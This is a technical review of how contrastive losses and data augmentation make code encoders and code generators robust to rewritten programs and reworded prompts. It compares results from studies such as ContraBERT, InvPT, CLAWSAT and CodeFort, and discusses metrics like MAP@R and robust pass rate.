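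If the training code averages over tokens, as many programs do, the balance between the contrastive term and the rest of the loss is very different. ContraSeq may therefore have performed poorly in CodeFort partly because of the weighting, but Zhang and colleagues report no tests with other weights.

CoIN's weight is harder to interpret because the paper's formula and its description disagree. The formula is

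L = L_LM + max(λ, L_LM/L_con) · L_con,

where L_LM is the ordinary loss and training treats the ratio as a constant when it computes the gradient. Yan and colleagues describe λ as an upper bound on the weight, but that would require a minimum instead of a maximum. If the ordinary loss is 0.5 and the contrastive loss 0.1, the printed formula gives a weight of 1000, while the description gives a weight of 5, which makes the two losses equally large.

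Their own tests fit the description better. On instructions with typos, accuracy was 65.6% without the contrastive loss and changed with λ as follows:

| λ | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 65.2 | 66.3 | 68.6 | 69.4 | 68.5 | 65.0 |

Under the printed formula, the contrastive term would be at least as large as the ordinary loss even at λ = 1, so it should have some effect there. It had none, which is unsurprising with an upper bound of 1.

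Sadrieh and Štefánik write their version with a fixed weight of 1000. If the original method used an upper bound, their reproduction gave the contrastive loss 200 times as much weight as the original did in the example above. They took the weight and the temperature from Yan and colleagues without tuning them, and acknowledge that tuning might have narrowed the gaps between methods. But they found that the loss changed the hidden states it was applied to, so they doubt that poor tuning fully explains its weak results.

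They tuned the weight more carefully for PPCL, a competing method that matches outputs. PPCL adds to the loss the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's average token probabilities under two wordings of an instruction. This divergence is a symmetric variant of D_KL and is at most log 2 (about 0.69). On a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, weights from 0.1 to 10 gave similar results. At a weight of 100, the average score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 0.51 to 0.35, and the score for the worst wording fell from 0.36 to 0.11. CoIN's accuracy, by contrast, peaked at a setting of 1000.

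### Batch size and stored negatives

Batch size affects a contrastive loss more than an ordinary one. When 256 programs don't fit into memory at once, one can process them in 16 groups of 16 and add up the gradients. This gives the same update as a single large batch for an ordinary loss, but not for a contrastive loss, because each anchor is compared only with the negatives in its own group. With one copy per program, each anchor has 30 negatives in a group of 16, compared with 510 in a single batch of 256, even though the nominal batch size is 256 in both cases.

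MoCo avoids this by storing negatives. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019) describes a queue of vectors from recent batches, in which each new batch replaces the oldest. *UniMoCo* (2021), which extends MoCo to labelled pictures, gives MoCo's loss as ordinary InfoNCE with the queue's vectors as negatives, so the number of negatives no longer depends on the batch size.

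The stored vectors come from earlier versions of the encoder, and training cannot practically send gradients back through all of them. If the encoder changes quickly, old and new vectors are no longer comparable. MoCo therefore computes the positives and the stored vectors with a second encoder that follows the first one slowly. After each step, its parameters θ_k become

m θ_k + (1 − m) θ_q,

where θ_q are the parameters of the encoder in training. A value of 0.999 for m worked much better than 0.9. At 0.999, the influence of the old parameters takes about 693 steps to halve. At 0.9, it takes about seven.

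A queue of ten thousand vectors takes up only about 31 megabytes if each vector has 768 numbers, a common size for small encoders. The second encoder takes much more memory, especially in a large model. With 6 billion parameters stored in 16 bits each, it would need another 12 gigabytes. The queue can also contain false negatives, because it may still hold a copy of the anchor's source function from an earlier batch.

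ContraBERT uses MoCo's second encoder, whereas InvPT uses a single encoder and takes its negatives from the current batch. He et al. justify the single encoder by saying that their rewrites preserve meaning, so the training signal from positive pairs is unambiguous. That is a reason to trust the pairs, but it doesn't explain why the second encoder is unnecessary, since MoCo uses it to keep stored vectors comparable. A better reason is that an encoder with 125 million parameters is small enough to train with large batches, so it may not need stored negatives. He et al. did not compare the two designs.

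### What the extra copies cost

With a batch of 256 programs and p = 25%, data augmentation replaces about 64 originals with transformed copies, so the batch still has 256 sequences. Batch augmentation keeps the originals and adds the 64 copies, which gives 320 sequences, of which 20% are transformed. Each training step then processes 25% more sequences.

Logit pairing between the two versions, or a contrastive loss across them, also needs both members of each pair at the same time. According to Zhang and colleagues, this doubles the memory for the quarter of the data that has copies, and otherwise takes the same resources as data augmentation. Lowering p reduces the resources needed but probably also the gain in robustness. The formula for L_ND implies that hiding names requires another pass through the model for each version, which Zhang and colleagues don't mention in their estimate.

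InvPT pairs every program with a second version, so its 256 pairs contain 512 sequences. Training one of its encoders still took only about 20 hours on four Nvidia H100 chips.

Adversarial training, which Kannan and colleagues used for images, would here mean searching for the most harmful transformation of each program, and that would take far more computation. Zhang and colleagues left it out for this reason. CodeAttack, an existing attack on code models, tries replacements token by token, so it needs at least one pass through the model per token. Producing one training example from an input of 4,096 tokens would take at least 4,096 passes, and producing the 64 copies in the batch above would take at least 262,000. CodeFort therefore draws its transformations at random, even though the robust pass rate depends on the worst of ten.

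## Results for models that represent code

Encoders are the simplest models for testing contrastive training on code, because their output should usually stay the same when someone rewrites a program without changing its behavior. A code generator, by contrast, has to use the new name in its output when a variable is renamed. Contrastive training has made encoders less sensitive to rewrites in every main study so far, but the gains are largest on the rewrites used in training, and some of the gains come simply from seeing rewritten code.

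### How researchers score clone detection

Most of these tests use clone detection, which means identifying programs that do the same thing. In one version, the encoder has to give pairs of clones a higher similarity than other pairs. In the other, a search task, it ranks a pool of programs by their cosine similarity to a given program.

The usual score for the search version is mean average precision at R, or MAP@R. Suppose the pool contains R other solutions to the same problem. Only the top R places in the ranking count, and the score for one search is

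AP = (1/R) Σₖ P(k) · c(k), for k from 1 to R,

where c(k) is 1 if the program in place k solves the same problem and 0 otherwise, and P(k) is the share of correct programs among the first k. If R is 3 and the ranking goes right, wrong, right, the score is (1 + 0 + 2/3)/3, or about 0.56. If it goes wrong, right, right, the score is only 0.39. MAP@R is the average over all searches, usually multiplied by 100. The most common dataset, POJ-104, has 500 solutions in C or C++ to each of 104 problems, so R is 499.

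Different people wrote the solutions, so a high score on the unmodified programs shows that an encoder handles natural variation. To measure invariance, researchers have to rewrite the programs and see how far the score falls.

### Early gains on familiar rewrites

ContraCode, an early test of the idea, trained a small transformer with 23 million parameters on 1.8 million JavaScript functions, using more than 100,000 stored negatives. The test set used 274 human-written solutions to 33 problems on the practice site HackerRank. It had 2,065 pairs of solutions to the same problem and as many pairs of solutions to different problems. In the harder versions of the test, an attacker drew 4 or 16 rewrites of one program in each pair and kept the most harmful one.

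The table gives the chance, in percent, that a pair of clones is more similar than a pair of unrelated programs. Guessing would score 50.

| Training | Ordinary programs | Worst of 4 rewrites | Worst of 16 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random network) | 72.3 | 22.7 | 3.1 |
| Filling in masked tokens | 74.0 | 25.8 | 4.5 |
| Contrastive loss | 75.7 | 65.0 | 58.3 |
| Both | 79.4 | 37.8 | 10.1 |

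The contrastive loss made a very large difference under attack, but some of that difference may come simply from training on rewritten programs. According to *Contrastive Code Representation Learning*, the masked-token baseline trained on rewritten code in the later experiments, which implies that it had not here. The attacker also used the same compiler transformations that produced the training pairs.

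In the last row, adding masked-token training gave the best score on ordinary programs but removed most of the robustness. One possible reason is that an encoder needs information about names to fill in a masked variable, and the attacker changes those names. The later methods ContraBERT and InvPT combine contrastive and masked-token losses, so they may have the same weakness.

Liu and colleagues built ContraBERT by continuing to train CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on functions and comments in six languages. They then tested the original encoders and the ContraBERT versions on POJ-104 without fine-tuning. For each encoder, they took the programs it had handled correctly, renamed up to eight variables in each, and counted how many it still handled correctly. With eight variables renamed, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT still handled about 40% of these programs correctly, compared with 64.9% and 65.4%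 for their respective ContraBERT versions.

They also repeated the training with one operator missing at a time. Without variable renaming, the two versions kept only 29.1% and 30.9%, less than the original encoders, though this comparison is rough because each encoder starts from its own set of correct programs. Leaving out any other operator lowered the share kept by at most about 4 points. Nearly all of the encoders' ability to ignore new names therefore came from examples of renaming, rather than from other changes such as dead code or reordered statements.

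Liu and colleagues included a control that ContraCode's clone test probably lacked. They trained both encoders on the same original and rewritten data with the masked-token loss alone. After fine-tuning, CodeBERT scored 84.3 on ordinary POJ-104 programs, the control 86.3 and ContraBERT 90.5. For GraphCodeBERT, the three scores were 85.2, 87.6 and 90.1. The contrastive term therefore accounts for at least half of the improvement on ordinary code. Liu and colleagues did not run the renaming test on the controls, so the contrastive term's share of the gain in robustness is unknown.

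Training with only the contrastive loss made results worse. The CodeBERT version's score on POJ-104 fell to 81.4, and when a decoder used its vectors to translate Java into C#, exact matches dropped from 59.0% to 34.6%. Translation needs detailed information about each token, and a loss on one summary vector does little to preserve it.

### Adversarial copies as positives

ContraCode and ContraBERT draw their positives at random. Jia, Srikant and colleagues (2022), in *CLAWSAT*, looked for the positives that an encoder finds hardest. Their method uses three versions of a program: the original x, a randomly rewritten copy x_r, and an adversarial copy x_a. With ℓ for the contrastive loss on a pair, the training loss is

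L = ℓ(x, x_r) + ℓ(x_r, x_a),

where x_a is the copy that makes ℓ(x, x_a) as large as possible. To find it, the method picks a random place in the program and uses gradients to choose the replacement or inserted token that raises the loss most. It might rename `sum` to `test`, or add the line `print("Network")`. (A print statement does change a program's output, so this is not strictly a meaning-preserving rewrite.)

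Jia and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on about 500,000 Python functions and 600,000 Java functions. They then fine-tuned the networks to summarise code, complete it and detect clones, and attacked each model by changing one place in each program. The table compares the F1 scores of ContraCode and training on adversarial copies for summarising Python under attack, with three ways of using the encoder.

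| Contrastive training | Encoder frozen | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContraCode | 15.5 | 29.0 | 39.8 |
| With adversarial copies | 19.1 | 30.0 | 40.7 |

Adversarial copies added 3.6 points when the encoder stayed fixed and only the part on top of it learned the task, but about one point when fine-tuning could also change the encoder. The last column uses a schedule that follows each ordinary pass over the data with a pass over attacked programs. This schedule added about 11 points whichever encoder it started from, so most of CLAWSAT's gain over ContraCode comes from the fine-tuning schedule and little from the adversarial copies.

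For clone detection in Java, contrastive training mattered more. Under attack, F1 was 64.4 without it, 68.9 with ContraCode and 69.3 with the full CLAWSAT method. Adding the attack schedule to ContraCode gave 69.1, which is hard to tell apart from CLAWSAT's result given a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.2 over five runs.

These results expose a general problem for pre-training methods. Fine-tuning optimises a different objective, and if its data contain no rewritten programs, it does not train the encoder to keep its invariance.

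### InvPT on six rewrites at once

The August 2026 study of InvPT is the broadest test of the four. He et al. continued training CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and both ContraBERT encoders for three passes over the Java and Python functions in CodeSearchNet. They then fine-tuned each encoder with the standard settings for clone detection and for classifying programs by the problem they solve. They used POJ-104 and the Java250, Python800 and C++1400 parts of CodeNet, a collection of competition programs.

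Each training pair contained one rewrite. He and colleagues applied all six kinds of rewrite to the test programs, one after another, wherever the language allowed. A Java program could therefore have new variable names, converted loops and reversed conditions at the same time, a combination that did not occur in the training pairs.

Without InvPT, the four encoders lost 20 to 33 points on clone detection. CodeBERT's MAP@R on Java250, for example, fell from 77.3 to 51.2. Classification accuracy fell by 21 to 50 points, from 98–99% on three of the datasets and about 90% on C++1400. Newer or larger encoders did no better. CodeSage, with 1.3 billion parameters, dropped from 72.4 to 25.9 on Java250 clone detection.

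The next table gives the scores on rewritten programs before and after InvPT.

| Task | Encoder | Java250 | Python800 | C++1400 | POJ-104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection (MAP@R) | CodeBERT | 51.2 → 59.3 | 62.2 → 70.6 | 25.6 → 31.4 | 56.0 → 62.0 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 53.5 → 62.3 | 65.9 → 73.9 | 30.3 → 33.7 | 58.6 → 67.3 |
| | ContraBERT from CodeBERT | 49.6 → 60.7 | 63.4 → 74.3 | 27.1 → 32.1 | 62.8 → 63.5 |
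| | ContraBERT from GraphCodeBERT | 53.8 → 62.2 | 66.0 → 74.6 | 29.1 → 33.1 | 64.2 → 68.6 |
| Classification (accuracy, %) | CodeBERT | 65.8 → 70.1 | 63.3 → 82.4 | 39.9 → 43.7 | 51.0 → 53.7 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 67.5 → 71.3 | 78.5 → 84.6 | 41.5 → 44.2 | 52.0 → 52.7 |
| | ContraBERT from CodeBERT | 67.3 → 71.4 | 72.6 → 83.3 | 41.5 → 42.5 | 51.2 → 53.2 |
| | ContraBERT from GraphCodeBERT | 68.6 → 71.5 | 78.6 → 83.4 | 41.2 → 42.9 | 50.4 → 53.7 |

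All 32 scores rose. The median gain was 8.07 points on clone detection and 3.56 on classification. The largest gain, 19.2 points for CodeBERT on Python800 classification, is an outlier, partly because CodeBERT started about 15 points below GraphCodeBERT on that task.

InvPT recovers less than half of the performance that encoders lose when code is rewritten. On Java250, for example, rewriting lowered CodeBERT's score by 26.1 points, and InvPT restored 8.1 of them, or 31% of the loss. The median share recovered over all encoders and datasets was 29.6% on clone detection and 8.7% on classification.

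Even these percentages overstate the gain in invariance, because InvPT made the encoder better overall and so also improved many scores on ordinary programs. CodeBERT gained 5.2 points on ordinary Java250 programs and 8.1 on rewritten ones, so the gap between the two narrowed by only 2.9. By the same calculation, the median gap in clone detection narrowed by about 4.4 points.

However, no encoder could be expected to recover the whole loss without a tradeoff. Solutions to the same problem often share variable names, and random renaming removes this clue. An encoder that ignored names completely would have no gap due to renaming, but it might score lower on ordinary programs.

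He and colleagues trained and fine-tuned each model once, and they advise caution about differences of a point or less. Their POJ-104 scores for the four original encoders on ordinary programs differ from those of Liu and colleagues by 0.7 to 1.2 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Small gains, such as ContraBERT's 0.8 points on POJ-104, could therefore be due to chance, but chance is a poor explanation for gains in all 32 comparisons.

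### Seeing rewrites and comparing them

InvPT trains the encoder on rewritten programs and adds a contrastive term that compares them with the originals. To separate the effects of these two changes, He and colleagues trained a version of CodeBERT on the same programs with only the masked-token loss. Without the contrastive term, performance on clone detection with rewritten programs fell by 2.28 to 4.52 points.

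| Points gained on rewritten programs | Java250 | Python800 | C++1400 | POJ-104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked-token training on originals and rewrites | 4.96 | 6.10 | 2.88 | 1.55 |
| Adding the contrastive term | 3.15 | 2.28 | 2.96 | 4.52 |

He and colleagues call contrastive learning the primary driver of the improvement, but in their results it contributes slightly less than training on rewritten code. Averaged over the four datasets, masked-token training on that code accounts for 3.9 points and the contrastive term for 3.2. Removing the contrastive term still lowers the score more than removing any other component they tested.

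Even the result in the first row may not be entirely due to the rewrites, because it also includes the effect of three more passes over Java and Python functions. The study did not test a version that received this extra training on unchanged code only.

The contrastive term also improved scores on ordinary programs. On POJ-104, it added 4.9 points for ordinary programs and 4.5 for rewritten ones, so it did not narrow the gap between them. On Python800 and C++1400, it narrowed the gap by about 1.2 points, which is within the noise. The term seems to have made the vectors better for search in general, much as SimCSE did for sentence vectors by spreading them out. It is less certain that the term made CodeBERT more *invariant* than the rewritten training data already had.

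The ablation tests the contrastive loss only as a whole, so it doesn't show how many of those 3.2 points come from InvPT's mask of several positives.

### Transfer to C and C++

InvPT's training contained no C or C++, but scores on rewritten programs in these languages also rose. On clone detection, InvPT recovered a median of about 36% of the score lost to rewriting for Java and Python, but about 17% for C and C++. On classification, the medians were about 18% and 5%.

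He and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the rewrites concern ideas the languages share, such as the equivalence of two kinds of loop or the reversal of a condition. The second is that the languages also share many keywords, operators and brackets, so the encoder receives similar tokens for similar code. They present these as the best explanations their evidence supports but have not tested them.

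The second explanation may be enough. InvPT rewrites loops in Java but not in Python, and this Java loop header is also valid C++:

```java
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
```

Java and C++ write loops in almost the same way, so an encoder that has learned to match a `for` loop with the corresponding `while` loop in Java doesn't need an abstract idea of a loop to do the same in C++. A language that writes loops very differently would better test whether the encoder has learned that idea.

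It is also unclear whether the encoders were trained on C++ before fine-tuning. He and colleagues write that the original encoders were trained on C, C++ and other languages. But according to Liu and colleagues, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT were trained on CodeSearchNet, which contains only Java, Python, Ruby, Go, PHP and JavaScript. If Liu and colleagues are right, the encoders were first trained on C++ during fine-tuning, in its ordinary form, and the transfer is more impressive.

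Some of the improvement in C and C++ is again general. GraphCodeBERT gained 8.7 points on rewritten POJ-104 programs, but it also gained 6.6 points on ordinary ones.

### Unfamiliar rewrites

InvPT's test combines rewrites in new ways, but each rewrite also occurred in training, so He and colleagues claim invariance only to this family of rewrites. ContraBERT's training included renaming but no converted loops or reversed conditions, and its results on the same tests suggest that little invariance may carry over to a different family.

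On clone detection with rewritten programs, the two ContraBERT encoders scored within 1.5 points of the encoders they were built on, except on POJ-104. There they were ahead by 6.8 and 5.6 points, but they were also ahead by 4.1 and 6.7 points on ordinary programs. Thus an encoder that had kept far more of its accuracy under renaming alone was hardly more robust when programs were also changed in other ways. Fine-tuning may have contributed to the difference, because Liu and colleagues ran their renaming test without it.

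Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, collected 51 program rewrites, including close counterparts of all six in InvPT. They tested 14 clone detectors with the full set, rewriting one program in each pair. Excluding detectors that prompt a language model, 25 combinations of detector and dataset started with an F1 score above 90%, and 21 of these lost at least 10 points. CodeBERT's F1 score fell from 94.1% to 19.9% on Java solutions from Google Code Jam, a programming contest.

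Xu and colleagues also compared different ways of making the same kind of change, such as turning an `if` into a `switch` with either a shared or a duplicated block. The alternatives led to different mistakes even with the same number of edits in the same places. A model that is invariant to one way of converting a condition or loop may therefore not be invariant to another.

Their study does not include InvPT, so we don't know how it would fare on the other 45 rewrites. A new threshold would also have reversed part of the F1 loss they found, because some detectors still ranked clones above other pairs but gave both lower similarities. This can't explain the losses in InvPT's tests, which use MAP@R, a metric that depends only on the ranking.

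### Rewriting the fine-tuning data instead

A simpler alternative to this pre-training is to add rewritten programs to the fine-tuning data. He and colleagues did not compare InvPT with this approach, so it is hard to say whether the extra training stage is worthwhile. Results from other studies are mixed.

*Auto-SPT* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned CodeBERT to detect clones among Python competition programs. Half of the training examples were rewritten using *ReCode*'s implementations of four common rewrites, including renaming and loop conversion. The detector became much more robust to these implementations, but only slightly more robust to a language model's implementations of the same four rewrites. Training on the language model's implementations protected against both.

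Neither contrastive training nor data augmentation helped much against 20 new rewrites that the language model had designed. A search for the most damaging combination of these rewrites could make an ordinary fine-tuned CodeBERT put a program and its rewritten copy 0.95 apart on average, where 0 means a clone and 1 means unrelated, compared with 0.24 for *ReCode*'s four rewrites. The new rewrites are much stranger than anything a programmer would normally write, so they are a better guide to deliberate attacks than to everyday code. But data augmentation clearly has the same weakness against unfamiliar changes as contrastive training.

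In the experiments by Jia and colleagues, whether ContraCode pre-training or fine-tuning on attacked programs worked better depended on the task. For summarising Python, a model with no pre-training reached an F1 score of 32.2 under attack when its fine-tuning included attacked programs, while ContraCode followed by ordinary fine-tuning reached 29.0. For detecting clones in Java, ContraCode scored higher, at 68.9 compared with 65.8.

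Augmentation can also lower accuracy on ordinary code. Adding ContraCode's transformations to supervised training from scratch lowered scores for naming functions and inferring types by 1.2 to 1.5 points. Those models were not tested on rewritten programs, so they may have gained some robustness that these scores don't measure.

InvPT takes less compute if one encoder serves many tasks, because developers do its extra training only once but have to repeat augmentation for every task. The two can also be combined, and CLAWSAT's results suggest that an encoder with contrastive training can still gain much from rewritten programs during fine-tuning.

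## Results for models that generate code

Contrastive training has so far done very little for models that write code. In CodeFort, the main test, a contrastive loss on whole programs raised a small generator's robust pass rate by 0.27 percentage points, while ordinary training on transformed programs raised it by 3.12. CodeFort's final training method contains no contrastive term.

### Scoring by the worst case

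Code is well suited to testing invariance because a completion either passes or fails the problem's hidden tests, so nobody has to judge whether two answers agree. *ReCode* bases three scores on these pass-or-fail results. For each problem and transformation, the tester randomly generates s transformed prompts, and the model gets credit only if it solves all of them.

Suppose the model writes n completions for every prompt. Let r(x) be the number of rounds, out of n, in which its completions for all s versions of problem x are correct. With one attempt per problem, the robust pass rate is

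RP = the average of r(x)/n over all problems.

If P is the ordinary pass rate on the original prompts, the drop rate is

D = (P − RP)/P.

The third score is the percentage of problems for which at least one transformed prompt changes the result, either from a pass to a fail or from a fail to a pass. For example, a model might solve 50 of 100 problems with the original prompts and still solve 20 of those under every transformed prompt. It might also solve 10 of the other 50 under some transformed prompts but not all. Its robust pass rate is then 20%, its drop rate is 60%, and its third score is (30 + 10)/100, or 40%. *ReCode* recommends reporting all three scores, but CodeFort reports only the first two.

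Scores for a whole class of transformations are even stricter. To get credit for a problem in the syntax class, a model must solve all s versions of it for every syntax transformation. CodeFort uses seven syntax transformations and sets s to 10, so a model loses credit for a problem if it fails any one of up to 70 prompts. A model with an independent 98% chance of solving each prompt would solve all 70 only 24% of the time. Real failures cluster on certain problems, which makes the penalty smaller, but a class score still mostly reflects the most harmful transformation in the class.

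Random sampling can also lower the robust pass rate. *ReCode*'s main experiments always take the most probable next token, so a model gives the same answer whenever it sees the same prompt. CodeFort samples five completions per prompt. A model that solved a problem 90% of the time, whatever the wording, would pass all ten versions only 35% of the time. A training method could therefore raise the robust pass rate just by making the model's sampled answers less varied.

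### How fragile code generators are

Early code generators did very badly on this measure. Zhang and colleagues tested three open models on HumanEval and on MBPP, a set of 974 short Python tasks, with five versions per transformation. The table gives the ordinary and robust pass rates in percent. The ordinary rate is higher for syntax and format because those prompts already contain half the solution.

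| Class | StarCoder | WizardCoder | CodeGen, 16 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 41.27 → 11.60 | 53.29 → 20.43 | 39.23 → 15.81 |
| Function name | 41.27 → 15.30 | 53.29 → 29.06 | 39.23 → 26.95 |
| Syntax | 59.34 → 4.21 | 61.09 → 9.86 | 56.78 → 5.54 |
| Format | 59.34 → 23.61 | 61.09 → 28.13 | 56.78 → 39.59 |

StarCoder's large fall, from 59.34% to 4.21%, is specific to models from 2022 and 2023, and the size of the fall also depends on the benchmark. In *ReCode*'s own tests, the large CodeGen model solved 15.9% of HumanEval under syntax transformations, but only 3.8% of MBPP, where the style of the code varies more.

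Researchers still use the robust pass rate. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025), for example, applies it to a system that translates C into Rust. But the broadest recent measurements use other tasks and scores, so they don't continue the series in the table. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 26 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and found that performance fell by an average of 14.1% when programs were changed in ways that preserve their behaviour. The models had to predict a program's output, which tests whether they understand code but not whether they can write it. Some of the changes also added misleading comments or false hints instead of only rewriting the code.

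Changes to the wording of a task usually do modest damage on average. *Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study, NLPerturbator, in which such changes lowered code generation performance by 4.8% to 6.1% on average and by 21.2% at most. Those models are older than GPT-5, yet the falls are much smaller than StarCoder's, probably in part because they are averages and not worst cases.

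In *Brittlebench* (2026), changes to single words in HumanEval prompts still made performance collapse almost completely, because models copied the changed words into their code, which then no longer ran. The size of the effect differed between models. CodeFort's masked loss addresses a related problem by keeping a model from learning to write the typos it reads.

A different approach is to measure how small a change can break a model. In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) test progressively more distant rewordings of a task until the model fails, then average the distance to the first failure over many tasks. They find that models break more easily on complex tasks and on advanced topics such as multithreading. The four models they tested, including Codex and Llama 2, are old, so we can't infer much about how fragile current models are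 in absolute terms.

### Three contrastive losses on a small generator

Zhang and colleagues tested their contrastive losses on the smallest of three CodeGen models, which has 350 million parameters. They trained it further on half of The Stack, a large collection of open-source code. In the first series of experiments, they varied how training handled context-free transformations, such as synonyms and dead code, and mostly used plain data augmentation for context-sensitive ones. All figures are percentages, averaged over the four classes with s = 10.

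| Training | Ordinary pass rate | Robust pass rate | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code only | 23.67 | 7.52 | 68.23 |
| Ordinary code, plus ContraSeq | 23.80 | 7.79 | 67.27 |
| Data augmentation | 24.10 | 10.64 | 55.85 |
| Data augmentation with the masked loss | 23.77 | 11.10 | 53.30 |
| Batch augmentation with the masked loss | 24.90 | 11.01 | 55.78 |
| Batch augmentation and logit pairing | 24.67 | 11.48 | 53.47 |
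| The same, plus ContraSeq | 24.64 | 11.51 | 53.29 |
| The same, plus ContraToken | 23.52 | 11.18 | 52.47 |

(The paper's appendix prints a drop rate of 62.27% for the second row, but the pass rates give 67.27%, as in its main text.)

ContraSeq, which compares the average hidden states of whole programs, raised the robust pass rate from 7.52% to 7.79% on its own. Adding it to a model that already had logit pairing raised the rate from 11.48% to 11.51%. The rate is an average over 4,552 results (1,138 problems in each of four classes), so a gain of 0.03 points is between one and two results, compared with about 142 for data augmentation's gain of 3.12 points.

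ContraSeq alone produced a small average gain but larger changes in some classes. The robust pass rate rose by about one point for docstrings and for function names, fell by 0.9 points for format, and barely changed for syntax. A gain for syntax was almost impossible because a class score can't be higher than the score for its most harmful transformation, and the model trained on ordinary code solved only 1.92% of problems after dead code was inserted. The class score would therefore hardly have reflected any improvement on renamed variables or converted loops.

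ContraToken compares hidden states at unchanged tokens. It lowered the robust pass rate in all four classes and lowered performance on ordinary prompts by 1.15 points.

The second series compared ways of handling context-sensitive transformations, such as renamed variables, and used data augmentation for the other transformations. It included ContraName, which separates the hidden states of different names, and the version of logit pairing that hides some names from the model's attention.

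| Training | Ordinary pass rate | Robust pass rate | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch augmentation with the masked loss | 24.83 | 10.75 | 56.71 |
| The same, plus ContraName | 24.60 | 10.87 | 55.81 |
| The same, plus name hiding | 24.82 | 10.94 | 55.92 |
| The same, plus name hiding and ContraName | 24.66 | 10.80 | 56.20 |
| The same, plus name hiding, ContraName and ContraToken | 24.42 | 10.42 | 57.33 |

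Adding ContraName to batch augmentation raised the average by 0.12 points, but lowered it by 0.14 when the model also trained with name hiding. Both changes are too small to establish an effect in either direction. ContraToken again lowered the average, this time by 0.38 points.

When Zhang and colleagues added ContraToken in this series, the syntax class improved from 7.82% to 8.17%, while the other three classes got worse. Syntax improved even though it includes renaming, where matching the hidden states before `i` and `b` should make it harder for the model to write the right name. Renaming may still have suffered, because the class score also covers dead code and other changes, but that wouldn't explain the drop in the other three classes. A more likely reason is that the loss pushes apart the states of different tokens in a program even when the model should make similar predictions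 from them.

### A better drop rate from a worse model

ContraToken improved the drop rate in the first series from 53.47% to 52.47%, even though the model solved fewer problems on both ordinary and transformed prompts. The drop rate depends only on the ratio of the two pass rates:

D = 1 − RP/P.

The drop rate improves whenever the ordinary pass rate falls by a larger proportion than the robust pass rate. Here the ordinary rate fell by 4.7%, from 24.67 to 23.52, and the robust rate by 2.6%, from 11.48 to 11.18. Even a model that solved only one problem would have a drop rate of zero if it solved that problem under every prompt.

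The same thing happens in comparisons between models, where the one with the lower drop rate can solve fewer problems. In *ReCode*'s tests of docstring changes on HumanEval, the 6-billion-parameter Python version of CodeGen had a drop rate of 60.5%, while InCoder, a code generator of the same size, had 56.0%. InCoder was more robust by that score, but CodeGen solved 10.4% of the problems under the worst prompts and InCoder 6.7%, so CodeGen would still be the better choice for someone who expects badly worded prompts.

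The robust pass rate has the opposite weakness, since it can rise just because a model has become better at programming. Reporting the ordinary pass rate alongside it exposes both problems.

### The recipe without a contrastive term

Zhang and colleagues' final recipe combines batch augmentation, the masked loss, logit pairing and name hiding, and leaves out all three contrastive losses. They used it to train CodeGen at three sizes and compared the robust pass rates, in percent.

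| Training | 350 million | 2 billion | 6 billion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 4.32 | 11.72 | 13.71 | 9.92 |
| Ordinary code only | 7.52 | 16.66 | 20.19 | 14.79 |
| Data augmentation | 10.64 | 22.90 | 28.06 | 20.53 |
| Final recipe | 12.51 | 23.15 | 29.56 | 21.74 |

The main reported gain is from 14.79% to 21.74%. Plain data augmentation accounts for 5.74 of the 6.95 points, and the more elaborate parts of the recipe account for the other 1.21. At 2 billion parameters, those parts added only 0.25 points. In twelve comparisons, covering three model sizes and four classes, the final recipe was significantly better than data augmentation in six (p < 0.01) and significantly worse in one (p < 0.05).

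Training on ordinary code, with no transformed copies, raised the average by 4.87 points. Part of this gain must come from better coding ability, because the ordinary pass rate rose too. Some may also come from more consistent sampling. If the robust model had been compared only with the original CodeGen, the whole increase from 9.92% to 21.74% would have been attributed to robust training.

On ordinary prompts, the larger models scored slightly lower with the final recipe than with training on ordinary code, at 45.54% versus 47.27% for the 6-billion-parameter model and 38.30% versus 39.61% for the 2-billion-parameter model. The smallest model scored about one point higher.

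### Most of the gain comes from dead code

The recipe's gains over ordinary training vary widely with the type of input change. Averaged over the three model sizes, it raised the robust pass rate by 17.94 points for syntax changes, 5.68 for format, 3.29 for docstrings and 0.88 for function names. For syntax changes, the drop rate fell from 95.02% to 54.95%.

Testing each syntax transformation separately shows where that improvement came from. The figures are robust pass rates for the largest model.

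| Transformation | Ordinary code only | Data augmentation | Final recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead code | 3.32 | 38.86 | 41.16 |
| Dead code, second variant | 14.39 | 55.13 | 55.15 |
| For-loop to while-loop, or the reverse | 50.35 | 50.49 | 50.81 |
| Swapped operands | 51.53 | 51.46 | 51.60 |
| Variable renamed to a name predicted by CodeBERT | 49.12 | 48.17 | 49.35 |
| Variable renamed to `VAR_0` | 49.28 | 49.05 | 48.14 |
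| Variable renamed to random characters | 37.07 | 37.07 | 36.03 |
| All of them together | 2.58 | 27.66 | 27.70 |

Almost the whole gain comes from the two dead-code tests, and plain data augmentation achieves most of it. One of the paper's examples shows what went wrong before. The task is to check whether all the numbers in a list are different, and the prompt ends with an inserted block that never runs:

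```python
def test_distinct(data):
    if len(data) == len(set(data)):
        if False:
            return True
```

The model trained on ordinary code added only `return False`, so the function could never return True. It seems to have treated the line of dead code as the `return True` it still had to write. The model trained with the final recipe wrote `return True` and then `return False`.

Because the training and test prompts come from the same generator, the model may have learned patterns specific to that generator. In the example, the dead block contains a line that the correct answer needs. If this is common, a model could learn to treat dead code as a hint. This might explain an odd result in the second variant, where the model with the final recipe solved 55.15% of the problems in the worst of ten versions but only 53.16% without dead code.

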